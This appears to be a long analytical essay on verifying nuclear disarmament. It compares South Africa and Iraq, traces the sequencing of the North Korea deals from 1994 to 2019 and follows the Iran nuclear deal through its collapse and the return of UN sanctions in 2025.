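6. On 24 March de Klerk told parliament that the bombs had existed.

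Inspectors worked in South Africa for 16 months before the government admitted that it had made the uranium for bombs. The treaty did not require it to disclose its past weapons work. In November 1989, officials had warned that inspectors would find traces of weapons-grade uranium even after three years of cleaning, so the government planned to admit making the uranium but deny making the bombs. Waldo Stumpf, who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, later said that an admission in 1991 would have made South Africa look like "another Iraq". That concern may explain why the government kept quiet in 1991, but it does not explain the original plan, which was made nine months before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

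According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the inspectors found about 400 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and immediately suspected a bomb programme. They did not ask about one, because their first task was to establish whether any uranium was missing. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," Stumpf recalled. By late 1992 hints of the findings had leaked, and the ANC was pressing for full disclosure.

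### How inspectors reconstructed the programme

The inspectors started with the uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a bomb of this kind needs. An enrichment plant concentrates it in a small amount of product and leaves a large amount of waste. All the uranium-235 that enters the plant ends up in the product or the waste, or is lost along the way, so inspectors can check whether the amounts add up.

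Small errors in measuring the waste can hide enough uranium for a bomb. If the uranium fed into a plant contained 1,400 kilograms of uranium-235 and the declared product contains 350, the waste should contain about 1,050. A 5 per cent error in the waste estimate would put the account out by more than 50 kilograms, about twice what the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. South Africa had this problem. Stumpf (1995) explains that more than 270 cylinders of waste held far more uranium-235 than the weapons-grade product did. Because the waste was worth so little, nobody had mixed the contents evenly or measured them accurately.

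In September 1992 the inspectors reported that the figures did not quite match. They then went through thousands of operating records to work out how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made, allowing for the periods when it was shut. A chemical accident, for example, had stopped it from August 1979 to April 1980. A year later the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that South Africa had declared all of its weapons-grade uranium. To hide enough for another bomb, officials would have had to forge many years of consistent records.

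After de Klerk's speech, weapons experts joined the team. They checked the arms manufacturer's records of the uranium it had received and returned against those of the atomic energy corporation. They also matched identification numbers on surviving bomb parts to the logbooks kept when the bombs were built, and interviewed the people who had run the programme. The sites they visited included the vaults where the bombs had been stored and an abandoned coal mine that had briefly held the first one. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete.

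Nobody had recorded how workers took apart South Africa's first bomb, or how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the programme. The IAEA could say only that it had no information suggesting hidden sites. It confirmed the dismantling in August 1994 but did not conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010, after staff had opened and measured every drum of waste.

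The inspectors also wanted some evidence destroyed, because drawings and bomb parts that can help prove a state has disarmed can also help someone build another bomb. The IAEA team recommended destroying the most revealing items and keeping the archive for only three more months in case of further questions.

### What Iraq destroyed in 1991

After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. Iraq was supposed to declare any such weapons it had and let international inspectors supervise their destruction. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme and a new body, UNSCOM, with the rest. The economic sanctions imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait would stay until Iraq had complied.

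Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who helped run the weapons programmes, advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew about, and Saddam did so. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed most of the rest, along with records that could have proved the destruction. According to a CIA review quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of Iraq's dealings with the inspectors, Iraqi leaders hoped to make their false declarations true after the fact. They expected the inspections to end quickly.

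Iraq's concealment was partly meant to protect its nuclear programme. Mahdi Obeidi, who led its research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, recalled that Saddam at first ordered the work to resume after the war. Officials then stripped Obeidi's laboratory to its frame, removed the topsoil and rebuilt the laboratory so that inspectors would find no traces of uranium. In September 1991 Iraqis surrounded inspectors in a car park to stop them from leaving with documents on nuclear weapons. Obeidi thought that by 1993 Iraq had no programme left to hide, because the inspectors had removed the machinery needed for one. The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq* likewise credits UNSCOM and the IAEA with eliminating most of Iraq's banned weapons capabilities, even though Iraq did not fully cooperate.

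But the inspectors could not confirm the secret destruction. Suppose a state made 200 bombs, blew them all up and kept no records. If inspectors dig up the remains of 160, they cannot tell whether the state destroyed the other 40 more thoroughly or hid them. Iraq sometimes made this worse by hiding evidence that would have helped it. It withheld documents showing that it had used up or destroyed its Scud missile fuel, because the documents would also have revealed that Iraq had made one of the fuel's ingredients itself.

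In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors that Iraq had armed missile warheads with biological weapons and had hurriedly tried to build a nuclear bomb in 1990. Iraq then led inspectors to a chicken farm filled with boxes of weapons documents and blamed Kamil for hiding them. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, Iraq admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "deliberately misleading".

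The CIA later judged that Iraq was trying to come clean, but at the time the documents mostly convinced foreign governments that Iraq was very good at hiding things. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a trap in which both continued denial and each new admission kept the sanctions in place. Saddam also had trouble controlling his officials. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of one of Braut-Hegghammer's talks, notes that they still behaved as if they had something to hide after he ordered full cooperation.

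### Inspectors, spies and Saddam's guards

After Kamil's revelations, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden so much. The investigation led to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Organisation, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The inspectors had good reason to search the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but a search could also reveal how to get past Saddam's guards.

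Saddam had reason to fear this. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA placed people in inspection teams and apparently used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In January 1999 American officials told newspapers that the United States had collected intelligence through UNSCOM.

Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security. This pattern alone does not show why Iraq blocked them, because the organisation that protected Saddam had also hidden the weapons. Recordings of Saddam's private meetings are better evidence, because in them he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest requests would endanger the regime. In 1998, shortly before the inspectors left, Saddam told his colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". Concern for his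 security therefore explains much of the obstruction in the late 1990s, but it does not explain the false declarations of 1991, when Iraq was hiding real weapons programmes.

Saddam also had less and less reason to cooperate. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He stopped cooperating in August 1998. In October the US Congress made his removal official American policy. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British planes bombed Iraq.

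For the next four years, no UN weapons inspectors were in Iraq to contradict what other governments assumed. American analysts knew that Iraq had hidden weapons successfully before, so a lack of evidence did not reassure them. When inspectors returned in November 2002, their chief, Hans Blix, described Iraq's search for evidence and witnesses as "almost frantic", but Iraq had little to show them. The most important violation they found was missiles that could fly about 30 kilometres beyond the permitted range. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

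The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that a few old weapons might remain, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. American forces later recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions from the 1980s, so even Iraq's government may not have known everything it had. The group also concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* that Saddam wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons after sanctions ended. The United States was wrong about the stockpiles, but it had good reason to want inspectors to stay after the weapons were gone.

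Coe and Vaynman think war would have been avoided if inspections had not threatened Saddam, because he could then have let inspectors go anywhere. They cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that a thorough enough search was possible. But the group worked under a military occupation, with the old government gone and many of its officials in custody, so its search is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved while Saddam ruled.

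It is also unclear whether proof of disarmament would have been enough to prevent the war. President George W. Bush reportedly told senators in March 2002 that "we're taking him out", and said privately a year later that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians into those who think Bush acted mainly out of fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism and those who think he wanted to extend American power. Better evidence of disarmament would have mattered much more if the first group is right. Either way, it would have made the war harder to justify in public.

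### Why South Africa was believed

South Africa had far more to gain from openness than Iraq did. De Klerk wanted his country to regain international respect, and he told inspectors they could go anywhere "within reason". The United States lifted its main sanctions on the day South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, four months before inspectors arrived. Those sanctions were chiefly about apartheid, so South Africa could get relief without proving that its bombs were gone. Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed, and the United States then told it that even proof would not be enough to get sanctions lifted.

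South Africa also left much better evidence than Iraq did. It destroyed most of its weapons documents but kept the records of its uranium, all of which had come from one plant. Even complete Iraqi records would have been harder to check, because Iraq could have made chemical and biological weapons at many sites and had used large amounts of poison gas against Iran.

Khrushchev claimed that a disarmed country would have nothing left to spy on. This was roughly true of South Africa, where de Klerk was already negotiating a transfer of power and had little reason to fear that inspectors would help to overthrow him. It was not true of Iraq, because Saddam would still have his own life to protect even after destroying his weapons.

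Foreign governments were also more patient with South Africa. The IAEA did not settle the uranium accounts until 2010, but no government threatened to bomb the country over the uncertainty about its waste drums. Iraq had attacked two of its neighbours and repeatedly lied to inspectors, so governments were less willing to accept similar gaps in its evidence.

Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because nearly all of them favoured South Africa. A better test would be a state with good records but a hostile government that feared a coup, or a trusted state that had burned all its records. The two cases show that a state can disarm first and still convince inspectors later, provided that it keeps evidence for them to check, such as debris, serial numbers and production logs. For Iraq in 1991, keeping such evidence would have meant admitting that its first declarations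 were false.

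## Step-by-step deals with North Korea, 1994 to 2019

Like South Africa's, North Korea's dispute with inspectors began with discrepancies in its account of its nuclear material. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Samples inspectors took at its Yongbyon nuclear complex indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea then refused to open two sites where inspectors expected to find the waste, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American intelligence thought North Korea might have hidden enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

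The United States negotiated a deal that stopped North Korea from making more plutonium, rather than insisting on first settling how much it had already made. That question stayed unresolved for years.

### The Agreed Framework

The two countries signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea would give up reactors that were well suited to making plutonium for bombs, and an American-led consortium would build it two light-water reactors, which are less useful for that purpose. The text, which the agency circulated as the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), put the main steps in this order:

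1. Within a month, North Korea would freeze its existing reactors and related plants, with the IAEA monitoring the freeze.
2. Within three months, deliveries of heavy fuel oil would begin, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy lost.
3. Once the parties had signed a contract for the new reactors, routine inspections would resume at sites outside the freeze.
4. When "a significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before key nuclear components arrived, North Korea would let the IAEA take whatever steps it needed to check the original plutonium declaration.
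5. North Korea would finish dismantling the old plants when the new reactors were finished.

The United States kept back the nuclear components that the new reactors needed to run, and North Korea kept its old plants, which it could restart if the Americans stopped building. The fourth step was the most dangerous, because North Korea would have to reveal its past nuclear work before it had a working reactor. It also had reason to doubt that it would get the reactors. In his *Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the project, but Congress controlled the money.

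By 2002 the two governments disagreed about when the full inspections should start. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, US officials said the inspections could take three to four years, so they had to begin early or reactor construction would have to stop while inspectors worked. North Korean officials were reluctant. President George W. Bush had named their country as part of an "axis of evil" that January, and they feared that the United States would get the inspections it wanted and never finish the reactors.

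The deal collapsed over a separate issue, uranium enrichment. On 16 October 2002 Washington announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a visiting American diplomat that they had an enrichment programme. North Korea later denied having said so. The consortium, known as KEDO, stopped the oil shipments in December, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor early in 2003.

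By then North Korea had received roughly 3.5 million tons of oil and work had begun on a reactor. Workers had poured the first concrete only in August 2002, although the target date for the whole project was 2003. Yongbyon had produced no plutonium for eight years, but the United States never got the inspection of past production.

### Action for action, 2005 to 2008

China, Japan, Russia and South Korea joined the United States and North Korea in the next negotiations, the Six-Party Talks, which began in Beijing in 2003. In a statement of 19 September 2005, reproduced in *Six-Party Talks, Beijing, China* (2005), North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and programmes. The six governments would carry this out in phases, on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action".

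The principle required each step to be matched by another but did not specify which steps went together. The governments agreed, for instance, to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". The next day North Korea said this meant before it dismantled anything, while the United States said it meant afterwards. The United States also took action against a bank in Macau that held about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea stayed away from the talks, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear bomb.

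The parties finally agreed to act in parallel in February 2007. *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (Nautilus Institute, 2007) gave North Korea 60 days to shut and seal Yongbyon and invite the IAEA back. In the same period, the others would begin shipping 50,000 tons of fuel oil, and the United States would start the process of taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea shut the reactor in July, three months late, after it got its money back from Macau.

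Xinhua's *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007) gives the terms of the next, harder phase, agreed that October. By the end of the year North Korea would disable its reactor, reprocessing plant and fuel factory and provide "a complete and correct declaration" of its nuclear programmes. Disabling meant removing or damaging equipment so that a restart would take some time. In return, North Korea would get fuel or other aid worth up to a million tons of oil in all, and the United States would carry out its promise on the terrorism list "in parallel".

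North Korea handed over more than 18,000 pages of operating records in May 2008 and submitted its nuclear declaration on 26 June, six months late. The same day, Bush told Congress that he intended to remove North Korea from the list of state sponsors of terrorism, which he could do after 45 days. North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower the next day, in front of television cameras.

### Samples and undeclared sites

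In its declaration, North Korea said it had produced about 37 kilograms of plutonium. Crail (2008) notes in *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* that a 2007 report to Congress had estimated the total could be as high as 50 kilograms, and the 13-kilogram difference was enough for about two bombs. North Korea also denied enriching uranium.

In July 2008 the United States therefore asked for "full access upon request to any site, facility or location", whether or not North Korea had declared it. This resembled the "anytime anywhere" inspections that Washington had once demanded of Moscow but then found it could not itself accept. When the 45 days ran out on 11 August, North Korea was still on the list. It stopped the disablement work, and its foreign ministry, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea threatens to renew nuclear program*, said the Americans were mistaken if they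 thought they could "make a house search" as they had in Iraq.

In its statement of 26 August, published by the Acronym Institute (2008), North Korea argued that it had owed a declaration and the United States had owed removal from the list. North Korea had the better case on the wording, since the October agreement did not make removal depend on a plan for inspections. But the agreement required the declaration to be correct, and Washington could not tell whether it was correct without checking.

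Within weeks North Korea had restricted the monitors' access to Yongbyon and begun to repair the reprocessing plant. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that restarting plutonium separation would take about a month, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., NK Agree on Draft Verification Plan* (2008).

American negotiators went to Pyongyang at the start of October 2008 and came back with a compromise. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008) summarises the terms. Inspectors could visit all declared sites, but undeclared ones only "based on mutual consent", and they could use scientific methods, including sampling. On 11 October the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and two days later North Korea announced that it would resume disabling its nuclear facilities.

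Part of the compromise was only verbal. In November North Korea said it had never agreed to sampling. It said verification would consist of visits, documents and interviews, the three methods all six governments had named in July. Space War's *Pyongyang says it never agreed to nuclear sampling* reports that verification would cover only Yongbyon and would start only after all the promised energy aid had arrived. About 550,000 of the million tons had arrived by November. North Korea also halved the rate at which it was unloading the reactor's fuel, from 30 rods a day to 15, so the remaining 3,000 would take about 200 days.

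Samples were important because North Korea could have edited its records, and inspectors could use samples to check those records against traces left in the plant and its waste. Hecker thought that samples, documents and access to scientists together would give "a high degree of confidence" in the plutonium total. North Korea knew how well sampling worked because samples had exposed its false account in 1992. Some officials thought North Korea was only bargaining. Gary Samore, a former White House adviser, expected it to allow sampling "if the price is right".

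The six governments met in Beijing in December 2008 but failed to agree on a written plan, and the Six-Party Talks have not met since. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors again. It tested a second bomb in May.

The sequence probably made this outcome more likely. Removal from the list was the largest political reward in the second phase, and the United States gave it in exchange for an unwritten promise. But withholding it had already led North Korea to start repairing its plutonium plant, so Washington had no safe alternative.

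### The offers at Hanoi

Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader since 2011, met President Donald Trump in Singapore in 2018 and again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. By then North Korea had tested six nuclear bombs and had also tested missiles that could probably reach the United States.

At Hanoi, North Korea offered to close Yongbyon. According to China Daily's *DPRK only asked US for partial sanctions removal, says FM* (2019), Foreign Minister Ri Yong Ho said it would "permanently and completely dismantle" all the plutonium and uranium production plants there, with American experts present. It would also make its halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests permanent. In exchange, it wanted relief from the parts of five UN resolutions of 2016 and 2017 that hurt civilians.

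Trump said that Kim had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety". Fortune (2019) reported that Ri insisted the request was only partial. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the five resolutions did most of the economic damage. They were fewer than half of the resolutions against North Korea, but they included the bans on exporting coal, textiles and seafood and the limits on importing oil.

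The United States asked for more than Yongbyon. Ri complained of a demand for "one more measure", and a State Department official said that Trump had challenged Kim to "go all in". The Arms Control Association's *Hanoi Summit Ends Abruptly* (2019) suggests on this basis that Trump may have tried to include nuclear plants outside Yongbyon. American analysts had already identified a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Days later Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, rejected any step-by-step approach.

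Ri's offer was close to what Soviet negotiators had called control of disarmament. Americans would have watched North Korea destroy the plants it chose to show them, but could not have searched for others. North Korea would also have kept its bombs and missiles. In return, the United States would have given up most of its economic pressure. China or Russia could then have vetoed any attempt to restore the UN sanctions, a problem the Iran deal's snapback clause was meant to avoid.

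North Korea had reason to refuse the American terms as well. Declaring its other nuclear plants would have given the United States a list of targets, and Kim would have had to do so while the sanctions were still in force. A smaller deal, closing Yongbyon in exchange for relief from sanctions on textiles or coal alone, might have suited both sides better, but the leaders left without publicly trying one.

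### Which steps lasted

North Korea could undo most of its own steps quickly, but some lasted longer than anyone had planned.

| Step | Taken by | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze of the working reactor, 1994 | North Korea | It restarted the reactor within about two months of expelling inspectors |
| Halt to building two larger reactors, 1994 | North Korea | The sites decayed, and it never finished them |
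| Fuel oil, 1995–2002 and from 2007 | United States and partners | They could stop shipments but not recover the oil |
| Release of operating records, 2008 | North Korea | It could not take back the information |
| Demolition of the cooling tower, 2008 | North Korea | It restarted the reactor in 2013 with another cooling system |
| Removal from the terrorism list, 2008 | United States | It put North Korea back in November 2017 |

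Demolishing the tower was the most spectacular step, but it hardly mattered. The halt to construction was effectively permanent, though it drew the least notice. Unloading the reactor even helped North Korea after the deal failed, because used fuel has to be removed from a reactor before its plutonium can be extracted. In 2009 North Korea reprocessed the rods it had removed as part of the disablement.

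The United States needed only a signature to put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism, but it waited nine years to do so. A step that is legally easy to reverse gives little protection if the government is slow to reverse it.

### Limits bought or delay paid for

The best evidence for small steps is the plutonium that North Korea did not make while its reactors were frozen. Its working reactor, rated at 5 megawatts, could produce enough for roughly one bomb a year. The two unfinished reactors that KEDO lists among the frozen facilities were designed for 50 and 200 megawatts, and together might have produced enough for dozens a year. The concessions were modest. Half a million tons of oil a year was worth tens of millions of dollars, and in June 2008 the White House (2008) called the sanctions it was easing "relatively minor".

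Rice (2008), then secretary of state, argued in *Diplomacy Is Working on North Korea* that the United States was learning more about the nuclear programme through the talks than it otherwise would have. The operating records support this, although nobody could check them properly without samples.

Critics replied that North Korea had traded the same reactor for concessions twice and used the time to build something else. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea Nuclear Verification* argued in 2008 that Washington had accepted watered-down inspections of a flawed declaration, and expressed doubt that North Korea would ever open uranium sites it denied having. The critics were right about the uranium. In November 2010, North Korea showed Hecker a modern enrichment hall at Yongbyon that he estimated held about 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in a building of the fuel factory that North Korea had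 agreed to disable.

The freeze was probably still useful, despite the hidden programme. Enrichment was at an early stage in 2002, and the plutonium in the first bomb test probably came from fuel that had sat under IAEA seals for eight years. If North Korea had been free to pursue both plutonium and enrichment from 1994, it would very likely have had a much larger arsenal by then.

The periods without a deal went worse for the United States. North Korea extracted plutonium and tested a bomb between 2003 and 2006, and from 2009 to 2017 it expanded enrichment and tested five more. This comparison is not entirely fair, because North Korea may have agreed to limits only when it gave up little by doing so. It is still better evidence for step-by-step deals than anyone has produced for waiting until pressure forced North Korea to accept full inspection.

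The step-by-step deals limited North Korea's known nuclear plants, but not its bombs or hidden sites. Negotiators put off the question of past plutonium production in 1994 and the question of how to check a declaration in 2007. Slowing the programme was worthwhile, but North Korea's need to hide things grew as the programme did.

### North Korea in late 2026

IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in April 2026 that North Korea had an estimated few dozen warheads, according to BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026). In August his agency reported a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) adds that an annex at Kangson appeared to have started operating in January. By late October North Korea had finished the outside of an extension to its original Yongbyon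 plant.

No IAEA inspector has been in North Korea since 2009. The agency recognised the new plant by comparing satellite images with photographs that state media had published of Kim's visit there in June, so it relied partly on what Kim wanted foreigners to see. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment plants. A repeat of the Hanoi offer would therefore shut down more centrifuges than it would have in 2019, but it would still leave several plants and the warheads in place.

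North Korea now calls its status as a nuclear power irreversible. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that Kim has said he could return to talks if the United States drops its "hostile policy" and respects that status. He is asking Washington to concede the main point before negotiations start, much as Washington used to ask Pyongyang to promise complete disarmament first.

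Trump wants to meet Kim again. On 4 December 2026, three days after Kim met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing, Trump said that he and Kim would meet "pretty soon" (The Korea Herald, *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader*, 2026), but no date has been announced. Victor Cha, a former White House adviser on Korea interviewed for *Why Trump should still talk to North Korea* (O'Connor, 2026), expects Trump to seek a deal that formally ends the Korean War, but calls it "a very open question" whether that would lead North Korea to disarm.

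## The nuclear deal with Iran and its collapse

The six governments that negotiated with Iran from 2013 had an easier task than those that had dealt with North Korea, because Iran had not built a bomb and IAEA inspectors were already visiting its known enrichment plants. The negotiators also specified who would do what, and when, much more precisely than those in the Six-Party Talks had. Iran kept to the deal's main limits for more than two years, and then the United States withdrew.

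### The interim deal of 2013

By November 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and almost 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. A bomb needs about 90 per cent, but reaching 20 per cent takes roughly nine-tenths of the work required to get there. Sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by about half.

On 24 November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In their *Joint Statement*, Ashton and Zarif (2013) announced "initial reciprocal measures" that would last six months. Under the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), Iran stopped enriching above 5 per cent, diluted half of its 20 per cent uranium and began converting the rest to a form less suited to further enrichment. It also let inspectors into its enrichment plants every day. In return it received some relief from sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and cars, and $4.2 billion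 of its own frozen oil money in eight instalments, two of which depended on its progress with the dilution.

Neither side risked much, because Iran kept all its centrifuges and the other governments kept their main sanctions on oil and banking. The two sides exchanged action for action, having agreed in advance on the steps and what each side would get in return. This arrangement held until the same governments concluded a full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015.

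### Cuts first, then relief

The negotiators designed the JCPOA around breakout time, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated this at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges to 6,104, of which it was allowed to use 5,060 to enrich uranium, and its stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. It could not enrich above 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations.

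A rough calculation shows where the year comes from. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 "separative work units", the measure engineers use for enrichment. Each of the 5,060 old centrifuges that Iran could keep running did slightly less than one unit a year, so together they would have needed a little over a year. Starting with the 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium would have saved time, but rearranging the machines would have added some.

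*Annex V* of the agreement sets out the sequence, and Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* gives the dates of the first steps:

1. On Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, the deal took effect. The United States and the European Union published the legal orders for lifting sanctions, but the orders did not yet apply. Iran began its cuts.
2. The IAEA checked the cuts and prepared its new inspections.
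3. On Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done what it promised, and the first round of sanctions relief began.
4. Transition Day, when more sanctions would end, would come in October 2023, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.
5. In October 2025 the remaining UN measures would expire.

An early Transition Day was unlikely, since the IAEA had taken almost 19 years to reach the same conclusion about South Africa. Some nuclear limits would outlast the UN measures. The cap of 5,060 working centrifuges was to last ten years, and the limits on enriched uranium 15.

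Iran made its nuclear cuts before it received sanctions relief, although the deal formally made the two simultaneous. It needed three months to remove some 13,000 centrifuges, ship more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and fill the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The Western governments wanted this order because they could not recover money once Iran had spent it. Iran could accept it partly because Implementation Day, when relief would begin, had no fixed date, so the faster Iran worked, the sooner it would get relief. Iran was also allowed to store the surplus centrifuges under IAEA seal instead of destroying them. If the other governments had refused relief at the last moment, Iran could have reinstalled the machines, although it would have lost the uranium and the reactor core.

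The deal did not make sanctions relief depend on a full account of Iran's past weapons research. Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Key Components of the JCPOA* notes that Iran had to give the IAEA information for its investigation of that work. In December 2015 the agency reported that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003, with some activity later. Its board then closed the investigation, although Iran had still not admitted to a weapons programme. Negotiators had likewise put off the question of North Korea's past plutonium production. Closing the Iranian investigation was probably sensible, but critics could later argue that inspectors had begun without a reliable baseline.

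### Snapback

The UN Security Council (2015) endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which also created snapback, a procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions if Iran violated the deal. Russia or China might veto new sanctions, so the negotiators designed snapback to restore the old ones without a vote to impose them. Any participating state could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the old sanctions lifted. If it did not, they returned automatically, so a permanent member could bring them back by vetoing the resolution.

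The deal also set deadlines for access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access within 14 days, an eight-member commission had seven days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply. Five votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit that the Americans and Europeans all wanted.

Iran had no comparable protection. Annex V provided for the return of UN sanctions after "significant non-performance by Iran", but the deal contained no automatic penalty for an American violation. Iran's main remedy was to complain to the commission and then stop observing its own limits, but this would give the Europeans a reason to trigger snapback and restore UN sanctions.

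American sanctions relief was also easy to withdraw. Much of it consisted of presidential waivers, and the United States promised only to "seek" the repeal of the underlying laws on Transition Day, eight years after adoption. Iran made an equally weak promise about the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Iran would apply the protocol provisionally and ask its parliament to ratify it on Transition Day. Neither government could control its legislature, but Iran had to make most of its physical cuts before it could know whether American relief would last.

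### The American withdrawal

Until May 2018, the IAEA reported each quarter that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iran twice exceeded its allowance of 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, but by less than a tonne each time. The Trump administration itself certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017.

Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected mainly to what the deal allowed, including the expiry dates and the lack of limits on missiles, so better inspection would not have kept him in it. By November the United States had restored all the sanctions it had lifted, including those that punished foreign companies for trading with Iran. European governments opposed this and set up a payments company for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million.

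Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then broke them in stages about two months apart, starting with the 300-kilogram cap in July 2019. It said it would reverse each step if it got the promised sanctions relief. Iran was using its only remedy cautiously, but the Europeans could not make companies defy American sanctions, and Washington added more.

In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback under a deal it had left. Thirteen of the other 14 Security Council members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed. The negotiators had protected snapback from a veto, but they had not foreseen that the country most eager to use it would already have left the deal.

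Iran's breaches became much more serious in 2021. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent and made major cuts to inspectors' access that year. Iran acted after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist and sabotage at its Natanz enrichment plant, both of which it blamed on Israel. In 2022 it removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras.

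### Who should return first

President Joe Biden wanted to rejoin the deal, but in February 2021 he said he would not lift sanctions before Iran stopped its excess enrichment. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, replied that the United States had to lift them first and that Iran would then verify their removal.

Iran wanted to verify sanctions relief because a published change in the rules did not guarantee trade. After 2016, many banks had avoided Iran even when trade was legal, because they feared that the sanctions would return. Iran wanted to sell oil and receive the money before it put its centrifuges away. The United States feared that Iran would collect the money and keep enriching uranium.

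Talks began in Vienna in April 2021, with European diplomats carrying messages because Iran would not meet the Americans directly. By the following March, negotiators had largely drafted a series of matching steps. But Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again under the next president, which Biden could not give. It also wanted to store its newer centrifuges instead of destroying them, so that it could restart them quickly if Biden or a successor broke the deal.

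The talks failed in 2022 over several issues besides the order of steps, among them an IAEA inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites and Iran's demand that the United States remove the Revolutionary Guards from a list of terrorist groups. The order of steps may have been one of the easier obstacles. Iran also doubted that a deal would last, and no order could have removed that doubt, because an American president could end the deal alone.

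### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

After returning to office, Trump opened new talks with Iran in April 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, two days before the next planned round of talks, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

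Just before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Enriching one bomb's worth from 60 to 90 per cent takes only about 100 separative work units, compared with 5,000 from natural uranium. About 200 modern centrifuges, each doing five units a year, could do this in five or six weeks. A hidden workshop therefore matters far more now than it would have in 2016. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told reporters that there was "a real risk" that Iran had moved centrifuges to an undeclared location (Defense One, 2026).

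Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before their power to do so expired. They offered to delay the return of sanctions by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but the Europeans thought this was not enough. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, and UN sanctions returned on 27 September.

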